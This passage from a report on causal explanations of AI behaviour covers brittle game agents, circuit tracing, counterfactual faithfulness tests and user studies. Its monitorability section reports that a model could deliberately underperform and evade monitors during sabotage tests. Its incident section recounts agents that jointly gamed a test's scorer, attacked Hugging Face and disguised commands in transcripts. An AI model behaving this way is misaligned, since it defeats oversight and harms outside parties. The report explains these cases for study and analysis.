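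For the controlled experiments in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the game so that they could change one feature at a time. In one example, they filled in a single segment before the start. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but it earned about a tenth of its usual reward. When they changed the segments or the player's starting place, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering any segment.

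A changed game might simply be harder, so Witty and colleagues also trained new agents in each kind of changed game. Agents trained with segments already filled in reached 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and those trained with random starting places reached 90%, so these changes left the game playable. But agents trained with enemies missing reached only 14%. The original agent's collapse when enemies were removed is therefore weaker evidence of memorising than its collapses after the other two changes.

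Druce and colleagues compare the agent to an actor with a script. If asked why he stormed out of the room, the actor can only reply that it was in the script, and he has no idea what he would have done in a scene it doesn't contain. They conclude that the agent's actions were "fundamentally unexplainable". That is right if an explanation has to give the agent's reasons within the game, because the agent had no general rule about enemies or unvisited segments. But the way it was trained does help explain its actions. Every game began from the same position, and the enemies followed the same timetable, so memorised moves earned as much as a general strategy would have.

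Witty and colleagues tested part of this explanation by changing the training. They made an agent take 50 random actions at the start of each practice game, so that it met more varied situations. Its reward nearly doubled in all the changed games, and in games that it took over from a human player. Training for longer on the unchanged game made the agent slightly worse at coping with changes. Witty and colleagues appear to have trained only one agent for each setting, so a lucky random seed could account for some of the doubling. Still, the result supports warning users not to expect an agent that has practised from one starting position to cope with others.

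### How much the learning algorithm matters

The CAMEL team also tested whether other algorithms would learn more general behaviour by comparing DQN with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. The team used CoinRun, a game that generates many variants of its levels, and changed how many variants an agent trained on. After training on 10,000 variants, PPO could handle 90% of new ones and DQN 80%.

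In CartPole, the team tested agents from a much wider range of starting positions than in training. PPO kept the pole balanced for 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%. A third algorithm, MuZero, learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan ahead. It did best at balancing the pole for up to 50 steps, which was how far ahead the team had set it to plan. Over 500 steps, it came between the other two.

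Druce and colleagues give no figures for variation between seeds, so it is hard to say how reliable the ten-point differences are. Every algorithm did well in the environments it was trained in and poorly in environments that differed even slightly. PPO still failed on 10% of new CoinRun variants after training on 10,000.

### Causal confusion

A system can also learn a general rule that uses the wrong cue, one that accompanied the right action in training but was not a reason for it. This is called causal confusion. One example is the network that braked when the dashboard light came on. Another is maze agent A, which received as much reward in training by following the floor as it would have by following the pill.

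The Amidar agent may also have had some of this problem. Druce and colleagues say in the paper on their Amidar interface that the agent was using the enemies as a "signal" for how to act. Because the enemies kept to a timetable, the agent could have used their positions like a clock to track how far the game had progressed. Removing an enemy would then disturb the agent's timing even if it had never learned that enemies are dangerous.

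Causal confusion is easier to explain to a user than memorising, because a confused system behaves consistently. Once someone has identified the floor as the cue, the user can use it to predict agent A's choices. An account of the training can suggest which cues to check, since a system can confuse only things that occurred together in training. If a vehicle met enemies only in open country during training, a leader should ask whether it reacts to enemies or to open ground. An engineer can then test the two separately in a simulator and, if necessary, retrain the vehicle with enemies in woods as well.

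### An interface for a brittle agent

After finding that the agent was so brittle, the team stopped trying to explain single moves and built an interface to show when users could trust it. The interface plots two quantities as the game goes on. The value estimate error (VEE) compares the reward the network expects with the reward the agent then collects:

VEE = Σ |Q(s_t, a) − V(s_t)|, summed from the current time N to the end of the game

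Here Q is the network's estimate in situation s_t, and V is the actual discounted reward from then on. For example, if the estimates for the three remaining steps are 10, 8 and 5, and the actual values are 9, 5 and 1, then the error is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8.

The distance to the nearest training sample (DNTS) measures how unfamiliar the current situation is:

DNTS(s_N) = min ‖F(s) − F(s_N)‖², over all situations s in the stored training data

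F is the activity of the network's second-to-last layer. If this layer had only two neurons, with activity (2, 1) now and (2, 3) and (5, 1) in two training situations, the squared distances would be 4 and 9, and the DNTS would be the smaller of the two, 4. Comparing screens pixel by pixel would work less well because, if only the player has moved, the difference in pixels is the same however far the player moved.

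A low error in the agent's estimates suggests that it has learned something general only when the situation is far from its training data. Witty and colleagues' experiments support measuring both the error and the distance from the training data. The agent overestimated how well it would do in unfamiliar situations, earned least where its estimates were worst, and did worst in situations far from its training data.

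Both measures have limits. The VEE can't be calculated in real time because the game has to be played to the end. The DNTS relies on the network's own features, and Witty and colleagues point out that a network could also fail by treating different situations as the same. If a maze agent ignored the pill, moving the pill might hardly change the distance, and the interface would show the situation as familiar even though the agent fails in it.

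The rest of the interface is simpler. Users choose among three agents and read a short account of how each one trained. One trained on the normal board, one on boards with extra ladders between levels, and one from random starting places. Users watch the agent play, alongside sentences that interpret the graph. "What if" panels show how the agent would do if someone added a segment, filled one in or moved the player. A panel has a green border if the agent would earn more than 75% of its usual reward, and a red one if it would earn less. The panels vary the game and not the training, but users can get some idea of what the training changed by comparing the three agents.

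### The 18-person study

Druce and colleagues tested the interface on 18 people. Some used the full version, and the others used a version without explanations. Participants watched the three agents in 12 video sequences, filled in questionnaires with a scale from 1 to 5, and then predicted the agents' performance from 36 still images. The group with explanations also had about 15 minutes of training, while the other group had less than five.

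| Measure | With explanations | Without | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | t = 2.72, p = .03 |
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.6 | t = 1.71, p = .058 |

Predictions were only slightly better with explanations, and Druce and colleagues call that result inconclusive. The interface was meant to teach users when the agents fail, but users may not have learned much about that. The team's later StarCraft study tested this again with different explanations.

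The paper's abstract claims a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance. The trust result is not significant at the usual threshold of .05, because p = .058, and the results section reports it as not significant. The paper also reports 10 degrees of freedom, but a standard comparison of two groups with 18 people in total has 16. Missing answers or a correction for unequal variation could explain the lower number, but the paper mentions neither. With 10 degrees of freedom, t = 1.71 gives a p-value of .058 or .059 only when testing for a difference in one direction. Testing for a difference in either direction gives about .12.

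The acceptance result is clearer statistically, but all four acceptance questions were about the user interface, not the agents. One example is whether the interface would help someone understand how the player will perform in different conditions. One group rated an interface with graphs, explanations and "what if" panels, and the other rated an interface without them.

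## Do causal explanations work for language models and the agents built on them?

The Amidar interface could offer "what if" panels because only a few things in the game can change. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list its input variables in advance. An analyst who uses one to summarise a field report might ask whether the summary depended on the source's nationality or the date, but the next report will raise different questions. Users can also ask a language model to explain itself, and it will usually give a fluent answer, but that answer may not be true.

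Causal claims about a language model can come from tracing its internal computation, changing its input text, or reading the explanations it generates of its own behavior.

### Tracing a single answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs one token at a time. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each token. A single neuron often has several unrelated functions, so a diagram of individual neurons would mean little to a reader.

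*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic train a replacement for the MLP blocks. The replacement's units, called features, often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. Training penalises the replacement for producing output that differs from the MLPs' output and for having many features active at once. The largest replacement for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

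To explain one answer, the researchers adapt the replacement to that prompt. They fix attention at the values it took in the original run and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the output matches the original exactly. An attribution graph then displays how the active features influenced each other and the output. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength

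A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s → t) is the weight that connects it to the target. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with activity 2 and weight 0.6, from a "say a capital" feature with activity 1 and weight 0.5, and 0.1 from an error term. Its input is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.8, two thirds of it from "Texas".

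Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential parts, and the smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group related features by hand and name the groups.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their graph of the computation contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and signs of a shortcut. To check this, they intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and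 activated California features found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

A user can find the model's answer for Oakland by typing "Oakland". The graph also shows the intermediate step, which helps predict answers in cases nobody has tried. A model that works out the state first should answer correctly for other Texan cities, while one that had only memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair might not.

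Tracing can also make vague claims testable, such as the claim that a model plans. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with "rabbit", and suppressing such features changed the probability of the final word. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half the poems they examined. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it represents the word before writing it and that representation affects what it writes. The claim that an Atari agent had "misunderstood" a diver came with no such test.

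The graphs predict exact results less well. For 36 + 59, one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the result was 91. The separate paths still seem real, since suppressing the last-digit path left the estimate of size mostly intact.

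### How far to trust the graphs

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which might compute the same output as the original model in a different way. Without the error terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

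Ameisen and colleagues also switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that strong paths in a graph usually matter. But when they made the same change in the original and replacement models, the responses were similar one layer later and then diverged over further layers. Claims about one feature's direct effect on another are therefore safer than claims about long chains.

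The checks in the published examples were also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A successful intervention doesn't rule out a different explanation, as with the swapping tests on simpler networks.

Some graphs leave out what a user most wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model did this through attention, which the method does not explain. In another case, the model refused a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody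 could trace the refusal back to those words. The replacement is likely to be least accurate on unusual text, which may be what an intelligence analyst most needs explained.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. That is too slow for an analyst who needs an answer within minutes, but a tester could trace a few representative cases before a unit receives the system.

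Newer work reduces some of these problems. Anthropic (2025) released tools that let outsiders make the graphs for popular open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) try to explain why attention picks out the tokens it does. Neuronpedia, which hosts the public tools, has also announced circuit tracing with attention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes a way to group features with less human labour. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also take images, but it still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

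### Changing one fact in the text

Users can avoid the model's internals by changing one fact in the text, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, define the effect of a concept C on the answer to a question x as

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

Y is the model's answer, c′ stands for each of the other values C could have, and KL is the distance between probability distributions used earlier for the pedestrian detector.

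In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a man of 54 and candidate B a woman of 26. Over 100 trials the model chose B 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and everything else the same, it chose B only 30% of the time. If we treat these shares as the model's true probabilities, the effect of gender is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

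The formula gives the size of the change but not its direction, so a user should also see the percentages. The model's explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender. Anyone who believed them would have expected B to stay well ahead after the swap.

Matton and colleagues compared the effects of concepts on models' answers with the models' explanations more widely, using 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and wrote the altered versions. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version. If a model chooses an option half the time, its share in 50 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 10 points. The researchers assumed that similar concepts have effects of similar size and pooled the data for those concepts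 to get steadier estimates.

They scored each model by the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations implied that the concept mattered. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, apart from scale.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Matton and colleagues say that GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models they tested, gave the most faithful explanations. The uncertainty is too large to be confident in that ranking. On the bias questions, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. All three models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

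Individual cases are more useful, such as a medical question about a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, at 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor who checked only the facts in the explanation would have missed the one that most affected the model's choice.

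Another question asked which of two volunteers at a bake sale was incompetent, a rich man checking the oven or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. The models nearly always answered that nobody could tell, and the two GPT models explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, although his behaviour was no less ambiguous. Mentioning income had evidently made them cautious, perhaps because of safety training. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question even though its explanations almost never mentioned income, so a model can score well overall while its explanations leave out an important influence on its answers.

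The method assumes that someone can change each concept without affecting the others, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Suppose a report says that a ship switched off its transponder and also that it vanished from the tracking map. Removing either statement alone might leave a model's answer unchanged because the other conveys the same information. Both would then seem irrelevant, and only removing them together would reveal their effect. GPT-4o also made some mistakes when it edited the questions. An operational user can run a small version of the test by hand if they ask the model several times and check that the edit changed only what they intended.

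### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Matton and colleagues prompted their models to do this, and the models still left out facts that influenced their answers.

A model's reasoning can also be complete and sensible even if it didn't produce the answer. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of Anthropic's tracing work, describes a maths problem in which Claude arrived at a number first and then generated steps that led to it. Checking only whether the steps look plausible would not show where the number came from.

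An experimenter can test whether a step in a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the step and letting the model continue. Suppose a model calculates the fuel needed for a 300-kilometre route at 0.4 litres per kilometre and answers 120 litres. The experimenter changes the distance in the written reasoning to 400 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 160, the answer depends on the written distance. If it still answers 120, either the model wasn't using that step or it detected that the new figure contradicts the question. Changing the distance in the question as well would help distinguish these possibilities.

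Even reasoning that drives the answer may be only a small part of the model's computation. In a July 2026 notice relayed by RSS Parrot, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing".

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model's monitorability is how well a reader can do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage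 tasks. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports that it affects most output lengths.

OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's alignment tests. The findings therefore don't show that Astra usually hides its reasons. But they do give users weaker grounds for assuming that a model had no bad reason for an action because its reasoning mentions none.

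Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

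### Finding the step that caused a failure

An agent built on a language model takes many steps, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. When it fails, a user wants to know which step or component was responsible. Saying that a step caused the failure means the agent would have succeeded, or would have been more likely to, if that step had gone differently.

Suppose an agent plans a resupply route in ten steps. At step 3, a search tool returns an outdated weight limit for a bridge. At step 7, the agent chooses a route over the bridge, and at step 10 it submits a plan the trucks can't follow. The choice at step 7 was reasonable given the limit the agent had, but someone reading the log will probably blame that step because the bad route first appears there.

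An engineer can test this with a replay, restoring everything to its state just before the agent received the limit, substituting the correct figure, and letting the agent continue. Because the agent's choices involve chance, the engineer runs the replay 20 times with the correct figure and 20 times with nothing changed. If 17 of the corrected runs succeed and only 2 of the unchanged ones do, the outdated limit was a major cause, and the unit should fix the search tool.

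The replay is stronger evidence than the log because it shows what happens without the suspected cause. The log records only the failed run, and any reasons the agent wrote there may be incomplete. More than one step can still pass the test. Replacing the route at step 7 would also rescue the plan, so an engineer has to decide whether to look for the earliest error or the last chance to correct it. The substitute also has to be something the tool or the agent could have produced, because if the engineer inserts a finished route at step 3, the success mostly shows that being given the answer helps.

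If two tools both return the outdated limit, correcting only one may change nothing, as with the near-identical training recordings. Replays are also difficult when an agent has acted on the outside world, because nobody can return a website, or a person who has already read a message, to their earlier state.

Someone could give the log to another language model and ask it to name the faulty step. The fairest way to measure that model's accuracy would be to compare its choices with the results of replays. Agreement with a person who read the same log could mean only that both blamed step 7, whether or not that step caused the failure.

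### What investigators could claim about a real incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

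The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could reconstruct who had asked for what, and in which order. They concluded that the attack grew out of joint efforts to fool the test's automated scorer, and "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. The cautious wording is appropriate because the claim about motives rests partly on what agents wrote about themselves, though the investigators could compare those statements with what the agents told each other and did.

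METR also says that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. That is plausible evidence of a cause, but giving the same agents only solvable tasks and counting how many still tried to cheat would check it more directly.

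The records were not fully reliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had made a command look like a different one, although the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no evidence that agents had successfully deleted logs but couldn't rule it out.

The three people investigating also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR thinks a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

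The causes in training are still unknown. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which could explain why they took on requests from one another, but METR's investigation did not cover training. According to The Decoder, METR wants root-cause investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded such behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. Investigators can use transcripts of the incident to choose which runs to examine, but confirming that a particular run was responsible would require retraining, as with the Amidar agent.

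## Which causes should a user be told about, and in what form?

Finding the causes of a decision is often easier than choosing which to mention. Druce and colleagues could use the causal model of their StarCraft agent to find what would have changed a given action, and there were nearly always many possibilities. A large change to one condition might change the action, or small changes to several, and one change could strengthen or weaken the effect of another. Even with only ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,023 ways to change at least one. The team concluded that an accurate causal model isn't yet an explanation, because someone still has to decide which changes a user with little time should hear about.

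A case from philosophy illustrates the problem. Some flowers die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. The two omissions made the same difference, yet people blame only the gardener.

### What counts as the cause of one event

Philosophers use the term actual causation for the relation between a particular event and what caused it. The obvious test, whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause, can fail to identify a cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) gives an example in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works. Without the shot, the poison would have killed Victoria, so the test wrongly implies that the shot didn't cause her death.

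The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that can handle such cases. In the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing the event while holding those variables at their actual values would have prevented the outcome.
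3. The event contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would pass the test.

In the murder example, we can hold fixed the fact that the poison never took effect. Victoria would then have lived without the shot, so the shot was a cause. The poisoning was not a cause, because the shot would have killed her whether or not the tea was poisoned.

Operational users may also need the answer to the simple test. Suppose the small-unit leader's vehicle turns back because its fuel is low, and a storm warning one minute later would have turned it back anyway. By Halpern's definition, the low fuel was the cause. But a leader who wants to send the next patrol out in similar weather also needs to know that the vehicle would have turned back even with a full tank.

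The versions of the definition disagree even about simple cases. Suppose lightning and a dropped match together start a forest fire that either could have started alone. Earlier versions count each as a cause, but the 2015 version counts only the pair as a cause and treats the lightning and the match as parts of it. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to show that one definition is the "right" one, and that the best he can do is show that a definition is useful.

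The gardener's failure to water the flowers and the Queen's have identical places in the causal model, so none of this distinguishes them. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) therefore adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are. When we ask what would have saved the flowers, we consider only situations more normal than what actually happened. Gardeners usually water flowers, so a world in which the gardener watered them is more normal than the real one. A world in which the Queen came to water them is less normal, so we ignore her omission.

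Halpern and Hitchcock use the ranking to let one event be more of a cause than another. The ranking also helps them explain why people who agree on a causal model can still disagree about causes, since they may differ about what is normal. For example, if a neighbour fails to water a holidaymaker's flowers during a hot, dry spell, some philosophers count the neighbour's failure as a cause of the flowers' death and others count only the weather.

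This flexibility makes the ranking hard to automate. Driving without lights at night might be rare in a vehicle's training data, standard practice in its unit, and illegal on public roads. Software can count how often something happens, but people have to supply the other norms and decide which ones matter. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave that choice open. Druce and colleagues write that ranking counterfactuals automatically in the general case "remains a research frontier".

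### Five rules and one decision

In the meantime, designers can use simpler rules, such as explaining why one outcome occurred rather than the alternative the user has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives the example of Jones, who throws potassium salts into a fire. The flame turns purple and ignites some nearby material. The salts explain why the flame was purple rather than yellow, but not why the material caught fire, since a yellow flame would also have lit it.

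Another rule is to prefer the fewest or smallest changes. Researchers measure this by sparsity, the number of features that change, or by proximity, the total size of the changes:

proximity = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the actual value of feature i and x′ᵢ is its value in the counterfactual. Designers can also prefer changes that could plausibly happen, or changes the user can bring about.

Madumal and colleagues' "minimally complete" explanation shortens the causal chain from an action to its goal by keeping only the first thing the action affects, the last thing before the goal, and the goal itself. Suppose a vehicle climbs a hill to get a wider view. The wider view lets it detect enemies earlier, which gives the unit more time to prepare and so reduces casualties. The user would hear about the view, the time to prepare and the casualties, but not the earlier detection.

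These rules can give different answers about the same decision. Take the failure that the CAMEL team planted in one of its StarCraft agents, which stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the number of marines was odd. In a constructed case, eight marines are fighting an enemy there when one of them dies. The agent stops attacking, and the player asks why. It would have continued if

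- the marine had survived, leaving eight;
- another marine had died too, leaving six;
- the enemy had been in the bottom right quadrant; or
- the developers had not planted the failure.

| Rule | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a moment ago | The marine had survived | Nothing else relevant has changed |
| Smallest change | The marine had survived, or another had died | Each changes one number by one |
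| Plausibility, judged by what is normal | No planted failure | Deaths are routine in this game, but sabotage is not |
| What the player can act on | The enemy had been elsewhere | The player can lure it away |
| Minimally complete | None of the four | The failure serves no goal |

Each rule also depends on further choices. If the player is comparing this fight with an earlier one, in which seven marines attacked an enemy in the bottom right, the contrast is the enemy's location. The smallest change depends on the scale, because there is no natural way to compare marines with distances. If ten marines and the full width of the map each count as 1, adding or removing one marine is a change of 0.1, and moving an enemy a quarter of the way across the map is a change of 0.25. But if the enemy were only 0.05 from the edge of the quadrant, moving it over the edge would be the smallest change.

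The enemy's location is probably the most useful answer for someone who has to keep playing. Druce and colleagues often saw participants who had received explanations use their own units to draw enemies out of that corner. But a player told only about the location will avoid the corner even with eight marines, when the agent would fight normally there. In this case, the designers could state the whole rule. For more complicated behaviour, *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) proposes giving people several different counterfactuals, since they may be unable to act on the first one.

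It makes sense to require that the changed situation could really occur, but the link between the change and the decision may be real even if it seems implausible. Some CAMEL participants understood correct explanations of the planted failures but rejected them because no human would fail that way. Software that chose the most plausible-sounding cause would hide the failures that users most need to know about.

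The usual automatic measures are also a poor guide to which counterfactuals people like. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven measures, including sparsity and proximity. Across all the counterfactuals, only one measure correlated significantly with the combined rating, and that correlation was just 0.31. Some relationships changed direction between datasets. For example, counterfactuals whose changed features were less related to each other tended to get lower ratings for mushrooms but higher ratings for obesity. Models that combined several measures mostly predicted the ratings worse than simply guessing the average.

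With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, Liedeker and colleagues could have missed moderate relationships. The ratings also record what people thought of the explanations, and people can like an explanation without learning anything from it.

### "If you had" or "because you"

An explanation can state the same cause as a counterfactual ("you would have been under the limit if you had drunk less") or with "because" ("you were over the limit because you drank a lot"). Both sentences make causal claims, but psychologists often call only the "because" sentence a causal explanation.

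*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared the two forms in four experiments. The abstract gives 731 participants, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 720. Some participants used an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive. Others used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, with the same cases under unfamiliar labels. Everyone saw 16 decisions with explanations and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then saw 16 new cases without explanations and either predicted the app's decision or made their own, such as whether they would be prepared to drive.

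| Experiment | App's decisions | Participants' task | Judged more helpful | Form with more matches to the app | Matches, familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Predict the app | Counterfactual | No difference | 66% / 56% |
| 2 | Correct | Decide themselves | Counterfactual, not significantly | Counterfactual | 63% / 57% |
| 3a | Wrong | Predict the app | No difference | No difference | 42% / 52% |
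| 3b | Wrong | Decide themselves | No difference | No difference | 43% / 53% |

Someone guessing the app's output would be right half the time. In the first experiment, people preferred counterfactuals but didn't predict the output any better with them, so asking users which explanation they find helpful is not a safe way to choose between the two types.

The advantage in the second experiment was uneven. Counterfactuals did better by more than five percentage points on eight of the 16 cases, and "because" sentences did better by that much on six. Counterfactuals helped more when the app's verdict was good, and "because" sentences helped more when it was bad. In both situations, the more helpful sentence mentioned the bad outcome. If this holds for other systems, a leader might learn more from hearing that a successful patrol would have failed on an icy road, and that a failed patrol failed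 because the road was icy.

The experiments with the wrong app are more worrying. After seeing 16 wrong decisions about drinkers, with explanations that had the causes backwards, people still tended to predict that the app would get the next cases right. Their knowledge of alcohol partly protected their own decisions. They matched the app, which was always wrong, in 43% of cases, so they were right in the other 57%. They had no such knowledge of the chemicals and matched the app about half the time. Neither form of explanation made a difference. The cases were all close to the legal limit, so the errors were not obvious, and few real systems are wrong every time.

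### Simple categories, exact numbers and ranges

An earlier experiment with the drinking app, *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), also included a group that got only a description of the app's decision. The 127 participants predicted 40 decisions, with feedback and an explanation or description after each answer, and then 40 more without any help. Across all 80, people given counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, those given "because" sentences 61.4%, and those given descriptions 59.0%. Only the difference between counterfactuals and descriptions was significant. People given counterfactuals also trusted the app more than those given "because" sentences (26.2 versus 20.2 on a summed scale), although their predictions were hardly better.

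The feature people had to consider mattered more. They were more accurate about sex and about whether the drinker's stomach was full or empty than about weight or how long the drinking lasted. With practice, they improved on the two either-or features but not on the numerical ones, whatever explanation they had received. Warren and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the number of possible values, since duration took 60 different values in their materials and weight 36. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), Warren's doctoral thesis, reports that people understood explanations that used categories more readily in this experiment and two larger ones.

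This is a reason to give users causes in a few plain categories where possible, but categories lose information. A leader will probably find "it turns back when the battery is low" easier to learn than "it turns back below 34%", but can't tell from the first version whether 40% is enough.

Giving users a range might be a good compromise. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with help from an AI. One group got no explanations, and another got importance scores for each feature. A third got point counterfactuals, which gave exact changes that would lower the AI's prediction by €50,000, and the fourth got interval counterfactuals, which gave ranges instead. For example, a point counterfactual might give a living area of 92 square metres, and an interval counterfactual might give 88 to 96.

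When participants could see the AI's prediction and any explanation, those given intervals estimated the house's true price more accurately than those given no explanation. The improvement for point counterfactuals was smaller and not significant (p = 0.079). Participants later chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI, which the researchers call demonstrated trust. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations when all ten of the house's features were visible, but not significantly more often when three were hidden.

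Röber and colleagues claim in their abstract that intervals are clearly superior to the other explanations, but the differences between types of explanation were not significant. They also treat better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model. Predicting the AI's output is a more direct test of understanding, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. The researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the extra trust isn't evidence that people had learned when to rely on it.

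### Graphs, sentences and replays

A causal graph can display many causes at once, but its arrows don't show how the causes combine. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the same graph fits a forest fire that needs both lightning and a match and a fire that needs just one of the two. In the StarCraft case, arrows from the enemy's location and the number of marines to "stops attacking" would not show a player that both conditions must hold, or that an eighth marine removes the problem. Even experienced players may need help with a graph, like the one who was puzzled by the loop in CausalXRL.

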